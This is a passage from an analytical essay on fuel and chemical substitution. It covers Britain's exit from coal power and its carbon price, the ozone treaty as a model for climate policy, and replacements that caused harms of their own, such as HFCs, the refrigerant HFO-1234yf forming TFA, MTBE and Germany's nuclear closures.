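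The 86 per cent figure overstates how much energy would need replacing. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* that it counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, although about two-thirds is lost, mostly as heat. In transport, 105 units of energy, nearly all from oil, provide only 20 units of useful work in moving people and goods. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. By this reasoning, the extra 6 EJ of fossil fuel did about as much useful work as 2 EJ of electricity would have.

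But the correction doesn't reduce emissions, and wind and solar can replace fossil fuels only in generating electricity, which makes up about 22 per cent of the energy that users buy. Most of the rest is fuel burned in engines, boilers and furnaces. Electric cars and heat pumps can replace many of these, but they are not drop-in substitutes, because the owner has to buy a new machine and may need a charger or better insulation. China has electrified more than most countries. Electricity makes up 30 per cent of the energy its users buy, and its consumption of petrol and diesel has fallen for two years.

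When the price of gas in the United States rose by 50 per cent in 2025, power companies could switch quickly to coal because the coal stations were still there, and American coal consumption grew by 10 per cent. A new solar farm, by contrast, may have to wait for a grid connection. The Energy Institute's partners warn that grids and storage are growing more slowly than generation. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) adds that finance is a particular obstacle in poorer countries. Most of a solar farm's costs come before it sells any electricity, so high interest rates add more to its costs than to those of a gas-fired power station, which pays for much of its fuel later.

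This partly supports the argument about substitutes. Wind and solar power grew fastest after they became cheap, which suggests that their price had been an obstacle. However, emissions were still rising in 2025, when most new wind and solar projects were already cheaper than new fossil fuel power stations. A cheap substitute can win most of the new market while old equipment, slow grid connections and the incumbents' influence keep the established product in use.

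### Uses that are still hard to replace

Some uses of fossil fuels still have no cheap substitute. Most new iron comes from blast furnaces, where coke made from coal does more than provide heat. It forms carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from iron ore:

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

Hydrogen can do the same job and leave water instead of carbon dioxide:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

Making steel with hydrogen requires a different kind of plant and a lot of hydrogen, which is expensive to make from clean electricity. The final customer might hardly notice the extra cost. If steel accounts for 3 per cent of the cost of a car and hydrogen-made steel is 40 per cent more expensive, the car costs only 1.2 per cent more to make. The steelmaker faces a bigger problem, because its customers can buy ordinary steel from a competitor. As with refrigerant, a rule that covered every producer would matter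 more than a subsidy to the car buyer.

Aviation lacks an affordable substitute for jet fuel. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, since a kilogram of jet fuel holds roughly 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. Fuels made from waste oils, or from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, work in existing aircraft when blended with ordinary jet fuel, but they are scarce and generally cost at least twice as much. If fuel makes up 30 per cent of an airline's costs, switching entirely to a fuel that costs three times as much would raise its total costs by 60 per cent.

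Seasonal storage is expensive because the equipment would be used so rarely. Suppose a battery costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 15 years. If it stores solar power every day for use that evening, it charges about 5,500 times, and each kilowatt-hour costs 1.8 cents to store. If it stores summer solar power for the winter, it charges only 15 times, and each kilowatt-hour costs $6.67. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 45 per cent in 2025, but even that makes little difference to a gap this large.

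Power systems do not necessarily need seasonal batteries, though. IEA PVPS (2026), a report from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, finds that wind and solar can meet demand all year if countries combine them and build more capacity than they need in the sunniest and windiest months. Short-term storage and flexible demand help, and a few power stations that burn renewable fuels can cover the remaining demand. Building extra capacity wastes some electricity but avoids the need to store it for six months.

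Fossil fuels are hard to replace in steelmaking, aviation and winter power, which is a good reason to doubt that the world could give them up quickly. But this difficulty does not explain delays in uses where alternatives are already cheap.

### Whether the ozone treaty is a poor model

*Ozone and climate governance* (2018), by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, argues that people should stop talking about "learning from Montreal". It uses the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's distinction between tame problems, which have a clear solution, and wicked ones, which people can only manage. It classes ozone depletion as tame because governments could restrict a defined group of chemicals, five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and scientists could measure whether atmospheric chlorine was returning to its earlier level.

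Climate policy has no agreed endpoint. Governments disagree about how much warming is acceptable, and nobody in the debate proposes returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Proposed remedies include nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegetarian diets and adapting to a warmer world, and some conflict with each other. Grundmann considers a ban on carbon dioxide impossible because the activities that emit it are central to the economy. He also doubts that more scientific agreement would help much. Scientists had studied carbon dioxide for far longer than CFCs, yet governments acted on CFCs first.

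He is right that no single treaty could do for greenhouse gases what the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. But he also recommends dividing climate change into smaller problems, such as electricity, steel and cement, some of which might be tame. Since he wrote, electricity has come to resemble the CFC problem more closely, with affordable replacements and a measurable endpoint. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, so a ban on coal power is clearly possible.

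In contrasting the two problems, he also treats low-cost CFC substitutes as part of the original problem, although companies invented most of them after governments had agreed to act. Ozone depletion was easier to solve than climate change from the start, and regulation made it easier still. Parker and Young draw a lesson from this that applies even if the two problems differ. Governments amended the Montreal Protocol five times as they learned more, and the Paris Agreement similarly requires new pledges every five years. But Paris has no trade restrictions like Montreal's to make weak pledges costly.

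Early climate policies also seem to have induced innovation. From 2000, German law guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, which households paid for through their bills. This created a large market for panels while they were still far too expensive to compete. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built bigger factories to supply this and similar markets, and costs fell with scale and experience, as they had for the petrol engine. Costs would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because semiconductor research and Chinese industrial policy also contributed, and we cannot separate these influences by the order of events alone. Still, governments acted before solar power became cheap. Germany also bought much of its solar capacity at high early prices, while most of the benefit from cheaper panels has gone to other countries. This is hard to reconcile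 with the view that governments will not pay for benefits that other countries can enjoy free.

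## Britain's exit from coal power

Ratcliffe-on-Soar, a two-gigawatt power station in Nottinghamshire, burned coal for the last time on 30 September 2024. According to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, coal had generated public electricity in Britain for 142 years, starting with the world's first coal-fired power station, at Holborn Viaduct in London. Coal still supplied about 40 per cent of the country's electricity in 2012.

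### What filled the gap

The replacement for coal changed from year to year. The outputs below, in terawatt-hours (TWh), are approximate because several are calculated from coal's share of generation or from the tonnes of coal that power stations burned.

| Year | Coal output (TWh) | Coal's share | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 145 | 40% | High gas prices favour coal |
| 2014 | 100 | 30% | Renewables grow from about 50 TWh in 2013 |
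| 2015 | 75 | 23% | Renewables and nuclear grow; gas keeps its share of about 30% |
| 2016 | 30 | 9% | Gas rises by 43 TWh; renewables barely change |
| 2017 | 22 | 7% | Wind grows; gas falls by 5%; imports supply 15 TWh |
| 2020 | 5 | 1.8% | Renewables had already passed 110 TWh in 2018 |
| 2023 | 3.5 | just over 1% | Renewables supply about 135 TWh |
| 2024 | under 2 | under 1% | Ratcliffe closes in September |
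| 2025 | 0 | 0% | Renewables reach 153 TWh |

The biggest fall in coal output came in 2016. Wilson and Staffell (2018), in *Rapid fuel switching from coal to natural gas through effective carbon pricing*, found that output in Great Britain fell by 46 TWh that year and that gas replaced almost all of it. In 2015, by contrast, renewables and nuclear power covered coal's decline, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear helps offset dip in UK coal generation, 2015 data show*.

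Over the whole period, gas did not replace coal. Power stations burned gas containing 377 TWh of energy in 2010 but only 192 TWh in 2025, according to the UK government's *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026). Renewables generated about 100 TWh more in 2025 than in 2013, and net imports of electricity rose from nothing in 2010 to 30 TWh. Together, these increases nearly match coal's output in 2012. The renewable total for 2025 was made up of 86 TWh from wind, 41 from bioenergy, 20 from solar and 5 from hydropower, according to DESNZ's *Chapter 5* (2026), the electricity chapter of the government's annual energy statistics.

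Electricity demand also fell by about 10 per cent between 2010 and 2017, because of LED lighting, more efficient appliances and the departure of some heavy industry. That departure lowered British emissions, but the factories abroad that took over the work may have emitted just as much.

Measuring from 2012 makes coal's decline look a little steeper than it was, because expensive gas had pushed coal use up sharply that year. In 2000, coal's share was only 32 per cent.

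### Gas stations built for other reasons

Coal's share of British electricity had already halved in the 1990s, when hardly anyone was trying to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Governments had long restricted the use of North Sea gas in power stations, but after privatisation electricity companies rushed to build combined-cycle stations, which use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. Gas was getting cheaper, and European rules against acid rain had made coal more expensive to burn. Electricity generation from gas rose from almost nothing in 1990 to nearly 150 TWh in 2000.

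By the 2010s Britain therefore had spare capacity in its gas power stations, pipelines and import terminals. Wilson and Staffell consider this capacity essential to the switch in 2016. They expect that in Poland, which had no idle gas power stations, a carbon price would have acted in the short term much like a tax on electricity.

### Old stations and European pollution rules

A 2001 European directive required large power stations to limit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide from 2008. Owners could fit equipment to clean the exhaust or opt out. A station that opted out could run for at most 20,000 hours between January 2008 and the end of 2015, about 29 per cent of the time, and then had to shut.

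Owners had to decide by 2004, long before Britain taxed carbon, whether to opt out of the directive's limits. Many did because their stations were too old to justify the expense of meeting them. About 14 gigawatts of coal capacity, half the British total, closed in the five years to 2017. The directive gave many owners a deadline for closing, though it wasn't the only cause of the closures.

Britain's exit was also easier because nobody had built a coal station there since 1986. The energy company E.On had planned one at Kingsnorth in Kent, and the local council approved it in 2008. Protesters climbed the chimney of the existing station, the government announced in 2009 that new coal stations would have to capture their carbon dioxide, and E.On cancelled the project in 2010. If the new station had opened a few years later, it could have had 30 years of income ahead of it when the government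 decided to end coal power. Ratcliffe was more than 50 years old, so closing it stranded little investment.

### How a carbon price changes which station runs

In April 2013 the government introduced the carbon price support, a tax on the fossil fuels that power stations burn in Great Britain. Power stations already needed permits from the European Union's carbon market, but these had become too cheap to have much effect. The tax began at £4.96 per tonne of carbon dioxide, rose to £9.55 in 2014 and reached £18.08 in 2015.

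Electricity markets generally call on the stations with the lowest running costs first and add more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Suppose that fuel costs £20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity from coal and £28 from gas. Coal emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and gas about 0.4 tonnes. The carbon price at which the two cost the same is

(28 − 20) ÷ (0.9 − 0.4) = £16 per tonne

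The fuel costs are illustrative, but the result matches Wilson and Staffell's estimate for 2016, when European permits cost about £4 per tonne and the British tax added £18.

| Running cost per MWh | Coal | Gas | Runs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel only | £20.00 | £28.00 | Coal |
| With permits at £4 | £23.60 | £29.60 | Coal |
| With permits and the British tax | £39.80 | £36.80 | Gas |
| With permits and the tax, if gas cost £45 | £39.80 | £53.80 | Coal |

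The tax worked in 2016 because gas had become much cheaper relative to coal. Wilson and Staffell estimate that making gas competitive in 2013 would have taken a carbon price of £50, which corresponds to a fuel cost of £45 in this example (last row).

It was also fairly cheap for customers. When a gas station sets the market price, a tax of £18 adds £7.20 per MWh, or 0.72 pence per kilowatt-hour. Wilson and Staffell estimate that it added about 0.7 pence in 2016, or 5 per cent of the retail price.

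### How much the carbon price achieved

Wilson and Staffell call the carbon price the main reason for the switch in 2015–2016, but do not calculate what would have happened without it. Researchers who have tried disagree widely. In *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* (2021), Leroutier used the synthetic control method, as Dugoua did for CFC patents. She compared the United Kingdom with a weighted average of other European countries, which faced the same permit market and pollution rules but not the British carbon tax. She also cites earlier studies by Jan Abrell and colleagues, who used machine learning to predict what each station would have generated without the tax, and by Klaus Gugler and colleagues, who looked for sudden changes in emissions when the tax rate changed.

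| Study | Period | Emissions avoided (million tonnes) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrell and colleagues, 2019 | 2013–2016 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Gugler and colleagues, 2020 | 2013–2015 | 38.6 | 13 |
| Leroutier | 2013–2017 | 143–191 | 29–38 |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates is about station closures. Abrell and colleagues counted only the effect of running gas stations more and coal stations less. Leroutier attributes roughly a third of her lower estimate to stations that stayed open, a third to the closure of other high-emission stations, and a third to the tax adding to the pressure from European pollution rules. The part from stations that stayed open is about 9.5 million tonnes a year, between the two earlier results.

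The tax probably hastened some closures, since an owner is less likely to repair an old station that now loses money. But it is hard to say how many. Leroutier allows for the stations that had opted out of the pollution rules, and subtracts the effects of new renewable contracts and subsidies for burning wood to reach her lower estimate. Her estimates of the tax's effect could still include the effects of anything else that set Britain apart after 2013. For example, Britain had an unusual amount of spare gas capacity, so cheaper gas might have displaced more coal there than elsewhere even without the tax.

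In a later study, *Effectiveness of climate policies*, Gugler, Haxhimusa and Liebensteiner (2021) compared carbon pricing with renewable power by analysing the daily output of every coal and gas unit in Britain and Germany. They estimated that carbon pricing cut British power-sector emissions by up to 31 per cent, while wind power cut them by an average of 17 per cent. At its most effective, the carbon price cost British consumers €30 for each extra tonne avoided, compared with €54 for wind subsidies. In Germany, wind cost €206 a tonne and solar €978.

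These figures measure what consumers paid, which differs from the cost to society because the government keeps the revenue from a carbon tax and can spend it on something else. The comparison also leaves out the effect of early subsidies on the later price of solar panels, which was a large part of what German consumers were paying for. The comparison is better evidence about the quickest way to cut emissions with existing power stations than about which policy was worth more in the long run.

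### Renewable contracts and the closure pledge

From 2014 the government offered new wind and solar farms "contracts for difference", which guarantee the owner a fixed price for electricity. If the market price is lower, the owner receives the difference, and if it is higher, the owner pays back the difference.

The contracts came too late to explain the collapse of coal. Leroutier estimates that, apart from converted coal stations, projects with these contracts generated 1.5 TWh between 2013 and 2017. Even if all of that had replaced coal power, it would have avoided only 0.3 per cent of power-sector emissions. Most of the growth in renewables up to 2017 came from projects built under earlier support schemes. The contracts have mattered more since then, as renewable output has continued to rise.

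The government also subsidised coal stations that switched to burning wood. Drax in Yorkshire, the country's largest coal station, converted four of its six units, which allowed its owner to give up coal without closing the station. The converted units now generate about 14 TWh a year, though their benefits for the climate are disputed.

In November 2015 Amber Rudd, the energy secretary, announced that Britain would end coal power by 2025. The government later brought the date forward to October 2024. The pledge cannot explain the decline before 2015, and the carbon price better explains the fall in 2016. The pledge's main effect was to make a return to coal unlikely. Wilson and Staffell warned in 2018 that coal could recover if fuel prices changed or the government weakened the tax, as long as the stations were still standing. American coal power recovered in this way in 2025.

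The long notice also gave companies and the grid operator time to prepare. Britain had its first hour without coal power in 2016, its first day in 2017, its first week in 2019 and its first month in 2020. By the time Ratcliffe closed, the operator already knew from experience that the grid could manage without coal.

### The earlier loss of mining jobs

British coal mining once employed more than a million people. The workforce was still over 700,000 in the 1950s, but fell below 300,000 by the mid-1970s and below 50,000 by 1990. The historian Ewan Gibbs told Carbon Brief that the earlier losses were fairly gentle because new manufacturing jobs replaced mining jobs. The closures that led to the miners' strike of 1984 were much harsher, and many former mining communities are still poor.

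From 2001 Britain imported more coal than it mined. In 2013, when the carbon tax began, imports reached a record 50.6 million tonnes. Much of the mining work at stake was therefore abroad. Britain's last three large deep mines closed in 2015, the year of Rudd's pledge. Ratcliffe had 170 employees when it shut, and many stayed to help dismantle it, according to ABC News' *Britain's last coal-fired electricity plant is closing*.

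The carbon price met some resistance, largely from businesses that used a lot of electricity. In 2014 they persuaded the government to freeze the tax at about £18, although it had originally planned for the total carbon price to reach £30 by 2020 and £70 by 2030.

Estimates of the cost of the phase-out leave out most of the harm that coal's decline did to mining areas. Miners and their families had already suffered that harm, when mines closed for reasons that had little to do with the climate. A country that still has a large mining workforce cannot count on as little opposition, and it would be a mistake to treat Britain's earlier closures as a model for reducing that workforce.

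### Why Germany moved more slowly

Germany also had spare gas-fired power stations, which ran at only 18 per cent of their 24-gigawatt capacity in 2016. Wilson and Staffell calculate that running them at 80 per cent would have replaced all of Germany's hard coal generation and 40 per cent of its generation from lignite, a soft brown coal. But Germany relied on the European carbon price alone, which was too low to cause this switch.

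Germany also had more coal power to close, with 28 gigawatts of hard coal stations and 21 of lignite, some of them built around 2010. The lignite was mined in Germany, and the mining companies and unions had considerable political influence. Germany was closing its nuclear stations too, so much of its new wind and solar power replaced nuclear power instead of coal. German law allows coal power until 2038 and provides compensation for owners and mining regions.

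Mining jobs do not fully explain why Germany kept burning coal, since it also kept burning hard coal, 89 per cent of which it imported. Gugler and colleagues report that German coal stations were more efficient than British ones, turning 41 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity compared with 35 per cent, while German gas stations were less efficient, at 45 per cent compared with 59. Germany would therefore have needed a higher carbon price than Britain to get the same switch from coal to gas.

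### Substitution or policy

Gas replaced coal in the 1990s mainly because it had become cheaper. The same change happened later and more slowly in the United States, where shale gas displaced coal without a national carbon price. A cheap enough substitute can therefore replace an existing fuel without a climate policy.

In Britain in the 2010s, by contrast, gas-fired power stations stood partly idle while coal supplied 40 per cent of the electricity, and it took both cheaper gas and a tax to shift generation from coal to gas. The wind and solar farms that later replaced much of the gas were built largely because of subsidies. Substitutes kept the cost of leaving coal low, but policy strongly influenced when companies used them and, for renewables, whether they existed at all.

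### What Britain still needs gas for

Renewables have replaced most of the energy coal supplied, but gas has replaced much of coal's reliable capacity. A wind farm may produce as much electricity as a coal station over a year and still produce almost nothing on a calm winter evening. Gas generated 93 TWh in 2025, nearly a third of British output and 6.6 per cent more than in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025* attributes the increase to higher demand and a fall in nuclear power.

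Britain imports about half of its gas, so its electricity prices still depend on foreign suppliers. The margin between what its power stations can supply and the year's highest demand also fell, from 44 per cent in 2013/14 to about 20 per cent in 2025/26, as new wind and solar farms did not fully replace the lost coal and nuclear stations.

In 2024 the government set a target of clean power by 2030. Carbon Brief calculated at the time that Britain would have to phase out gas power without carbon capture about twice as fast as it had phased out coal. Ministers plan to keep some gas-fired power stations in reserve for when there is too little wind and sun.

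## Replacements that cause harms of their own

The natural gas that replaced much of Britain's coal emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. But it is still a fossil fuel, and leaks of its main ingredient, methane, add a strong greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. Other substitutes have been worse. Regrettable substitution means replacing a harmful product with one that turns out to do serious harm itself.

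Harmful replacements often begin with a rule that names a single substance. Companies that have to stop using it look first at its closest chemical relatives, which are the most likely to work in the machines they already own. But the feature that makes the substance useful may also make it harmful, in which case the relative shares the hazard. The relative may also have a different hazard that nobody has looked for, because few people were exposed to it before the ban.

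Bisphenol A (BPA) is a typical case. Manufacturers use it to make hard, clear plastic, to line food cans and to develop the print on till receipts, but it can mimic the hormone oestrogen. When shoppers and regulators turned against it, many makers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S, which has the same pair of carbon rings joined by a different link. Customers could not tell from a "BPA-free" label what had replaced BPA. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of bisphenols S and F and found them about as hormonally active as BPA. Most of the studies tested cells in a laboratory, so they are better evidence of a shared hazard than of harm to people who handle receipts.

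### From CFCs to HFCs

When chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs, they removed some or all of the chlorine and kept the fluorine. This protected the ozone layer, but carbon-fluorine bonds absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space, so HFCs, the chlorine-free replacements, warm the planet for much the same reason as CFCs do. Specialists could have predicted this, since the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had identified CFCs as greenhouse gases in 1975.

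A gas's global warming potential is the warming from one kilogram of it, usually over 100 years, divided by the warming from one kilogram of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol lists values of 10,900 for CFC-12, 1,810 for HCFC-22 and 1,430 for HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioning. HFC-134a was a large improvement, but each kilogram that leaked still caused as much warming as about 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

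By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year as HFCs replaced the older chemicals and people bought more air conditioners, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, in Kigali, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs as well. Rich countries began in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent cut by 2036. Most developing countries faced their first limits in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut by 80 per cent, while a smaller group starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 per cent by 2047.

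The secretariat expected that, without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It projects that the cuts will avoid 0.1 °C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5 °C by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment gave a range of 0.3 to 0.5 °C for 2100. Both estimates depend on how much HFC use would have grown without the amendment, which is hard to predict so far ahead.

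World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment. Emissions will take longer to fall, because millions of existing machines still contain HFCs that can leak. Asthma inhalers and aircraft fire extinguishers were hard cases for the original treaty and remain hard under the amendment. Governments agreed to restrict HFCs 29 years after they agreed to restrict CFCs, which HFCs had replaced.

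### A refrigerant that turns into an acid

A 2006 EU directive had already begun to phase out HFC-134a in new cars' air conditioners by limiting the refrigerant to a warming potential of 150. Most carmakers replaced it with HFO-1234yf, which needs few changes to the equipment. HFO-1234yf causes hardly any warming because its double bond makes it break down within weeks, whereas HFCs last for years.

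Both molecules contain a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached, and this group can survive when the rest of the molecule breaks up. The fragment then reacts with water in clouds:

CF₃COF + H₂O → CF₃COOH + HF

The first product is trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA. Rain carries it to the ground within days, and almost nothing there breaks it down. TFA is one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated compounds often called "forever chemicals".

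*Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini et al., 2026) uses an atmospheric model to estimate how much trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) comes from HCFCs, HFCs and anaesthetic gases. It estimates that the amount reaching the Earth's surface from these gases rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes in 2022. HFC-134a produced 69 per cent of the 2022 total in the main calculation, although only about 9 per cent of its molecules end up as TFA. The model accounts for almost all the increase that other researchers have measured in Arctic ice. In industrial regions further south, other sources probably contribute too.

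Nearly every molecule of HFO-1234yf becomes TFA, so a kilogram of it produces about ten times as much acid as a kilogram of HFC-134a. The preprint *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) estimates that HFO-1234yf from car air conditioners produced 100 tonnes of TFA in 2014 and 3,700 tonnes in 2024. The 2024 estimate ranges from 1,600 to 6,400 tonnes, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much refrigerant cars hold and leak. Europe released three-quarters of the HFO-1234yf, but most of the resulting acid fell elsewhere, much of it in the sea.

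HFO-1234yf may already produce more TFA over Europe than HFC-134a does, according to *TFA generation and deposition over Europe may currently see a greater influence* (Holland, Adam and colleagues, 2026). Worldwide emissions of HFC-134a are still around 22 times higher than those of HFO-1234yf (University of Bristol, *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe*). HFO-1234yf can produce more TFA in Europe despite this because it yields more as it breaks down, and it breaks down closer to where it leaks.

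### How dangerous the acid is

In 2022 the United Nations panel that studies the effects of ozone loss considered TFA to have low toxicity in mammals, according to *EEAP 2022*, a summary on an industry website. The panel also said that a German government review had found no risk except persistence. Newer animal studies have made regulators more cautious. In June 2026 the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction because of its effects on developing foetuses (ISPRA's *RAC-77*, 2026). The European Commission has yet to act on the recommendation and will probably take nine to 15 months to do so (Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant*).

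The European Food Safety Authority has also cut the daily intake it considers safe over a lifetime, from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Its summary, EFSA's *PLS*, reports that the most sensitive effect in animals was on thyroid hormones. The authority divided the dose that caused no harmful effects by the usual 100, then by a further 5 because it had no long-term cancer studies and little evidence about the developing immune system.

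For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, the new limit is 0.84 milligrams a day. Someone whose only source of TFA was two litres of water a day would reach that limit if the water contained 420 micrograms per litre. European tap water typically contains around 1 microgram per litre, although food adds to total intake. Wallington, Madronich and colleagues argue on similar grounds that safety margins are wide, both now and at the concentrations they expect in future.

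This is consistent with the proposed classification, which describes what TFA can do at a high enough dose rather than what it does at present levels. The stronger argument for acting now is that TFA accumulates and is very hard to remove from water. If the safe level turns out to be lower than regulators think, cutting emissions will not remove what is already there. Arp (2024), who considers TFA a global threat, cites a German study in which it made up more than 90 per cent by weight of the PFAS in drinking water sources. That figure shows how widespread TFA is but not its share of the danger, since other PFAS are harmful at much lower doses.

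Scientists also disagree about where TFA comes from. In a toxicity review, Dekant reported the view that most TFA in the environment is natural, but Hart and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found too little evidence for any natural source. Danish groundwater measurements reported by SETAC (2026), a society of environmental scientists, fit the second view better. Researchers detected no TFA in water from before 1960 and rising amounts in later water. But HFC-134a came into wide use only in the 1990s, so the early part of that rise must have had other causes, such as pesticides.

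### What replaced lead in petrol

Refiners that stopped using lead had to raise octane in other ways, and some used more benzene and other aromatics (ring-shaped molecules). Benzene causes leukaemia. From 1995 the United States required cleaner petrol in its smoggiest cities, with benzene limited to 1 per cent, and it later set a stricter average for nearly all petrol. Removing lead also helped to control benzene, because lead damages catalytic converters, which destroy much of the benzene in exhaust.

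MTBE, another replacement, contaminated groundwater. It made petrol burn more cleanly, so its use grew further after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. But it dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so when storage tanks leaked, it spread further than the rest of the petrol. A few tens of micrograms per litre can make water taste of turpentine. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, lost wells that supplied about half its water to the contamination. California decided in 1999 to ban MTBE, and most American refiners replaced it with ethanol in 2006. Regulators had judged MTBE mainly by its effect on exhaust emissions, so they gave too little weight to leaking tanks.

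### When the replacement is an older technology

An older technology that is still in use can also replace a withdrawn one. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the results in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power stations and a machine learning model to predict how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal power and imports filled most of the gap.

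In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear closures cost about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from some 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to believe the closures were worthwhile.

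The study calculates the deaths from general evidence about pollution and mortality, and the total cost depends heavily on the money value placed on a life. It also assumes that Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. If the closures encouraged it to build more, the cost was lower. These objections cast more doubt on the size of the cost than on its existence, because coal stations had spare capacity and burned more coal.

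Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared deaths in 21 cities where prices had risen by different amounts. They found that higher prices led people to use less electricity and increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation.

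The Japanese government also urged people to save electricity, and the effect of those appeals is hard to separate from that of prices. The comparison with the accident also leaves out any further accident the shutdown might have prevented. Even so, both studies show that a government deciding whether to withdraw something has to consider what people will use instead. The same applies to withdrawing an AI model whose users might move to a less safe one.

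Gas and wood can replace coal, but both may cause harms of their own. Generating a megawatt-hour of electricity from gas emits about half a tonne less carbon dioxide than generating it from coal, and uses roughly 145 kilograms of methane. Over 20 years, a kilogram of methane causes about 80 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so gas loses its advantage if about 4 per cent of it leaks. Over a century, methane causes about 30 times as much warming, and the threshold is about 10 per cent. Counting the methane that escapes from coal mines would raise both thresholds.

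Burning wood releases at least as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as burning coal. The climate benefit depends on new trees absorbing that carbon later. It can come within years if the fuel is offcuts that would soon have rotted anyway, but it can take decades if whole trees are felled for fuel.

### Whether a flawed substitute is worth having

A substitute with serious faults can still be much better than what it replaces. The table compares the effects of leaking one kilogram of each of several refrigerants.

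| Refrigerant | Ozone damage (CFC-12 = 1) | Warming (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | TFA formed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10.9 | 0 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1.81 | 0 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1.43 | about 0.1 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | less than 0.005 | about 1 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a ended the damage to ozone and cut the warming by 87 per cent. HFC-134a would cause as much warming as CFC-12 once did if leaks became 7.6 times as large. At 2016 growth rates, that would take 15 to 21 years, so HFC-134a needed limits too. But the ozone layer would have kept thinning if governments had waited in 1987 for a refrigerant with no faults.

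The next switch is harder to judge because it replaces a well-understood harm with an uncertain one. According to SETAC, Cora Young of York University has proposed a measure that compares the amount of TFA a gas forms with the warming it causes. Any such measure requires a judgement about how much warming is worth accepting to prevent a kilogram of TFA.

Carbon dioxide looks best in the table, but it needs equipment that can withstand much higher pressures. *Trifluoroacetic acid TFA assessment for classification in new hazard classes submitted*, from BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, lists carbon dioxide, hydrocarbons, ammonia and air among market-ready alternatives. Hydrocarbons burn and ammonia is poisonous, and CFCs were originally attractive because they avoided these faults. A less efficient replacement can also add emissions through its electricity use. If a machine without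 HFCs used 200 kilowatt-hours more a year for 15 years, and each megawatt-hour caused half a tonne of emissions, the extra 1.5 tonnes would cancel the benefit of avoiding a one-kilogram leak of HFC-134a.

### Checking substitutes before adopting them

Alternatives assessment is a procedure for comparing options before a company or regulator chooses one. It starts with the job the chemical does, so the options include other processes and doing without it. A shop that wants to stop using BPA in receipts could buy paper with bisphenol S, but it could also email receipts. Assessors then compare each option's toxicity, persistence, performance and cost, and check whether it would cause harm where the original did not, as MTBE did by contaminating groundwater.

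Assessing substitutes takes time, during which the old product stays in use. Suppose a product does 100 units of harm a year and an available substitute does 20. A three-year assessment finds another that does 5. Waiting for the second substitute causes 240 units of avoidable harm. It then prevents 15 more units a year than the first would have, so making up for the delay takes 16 years. Adopting the first substitute at once and the second three years later would be better still, provided that companies are willing to switch twice.

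The 1990 American law that carried out the Montreal Protocol required the Environmental Protection Agency to compare the overall risks of substitutes, and the agency approved many uses of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). When it tried to withdraw some of those approvals in 2015, two chemical companies sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not use that part of the law to make companies replace HFCs if they had already stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2020, Congress passed a new law to reduce HFCs.

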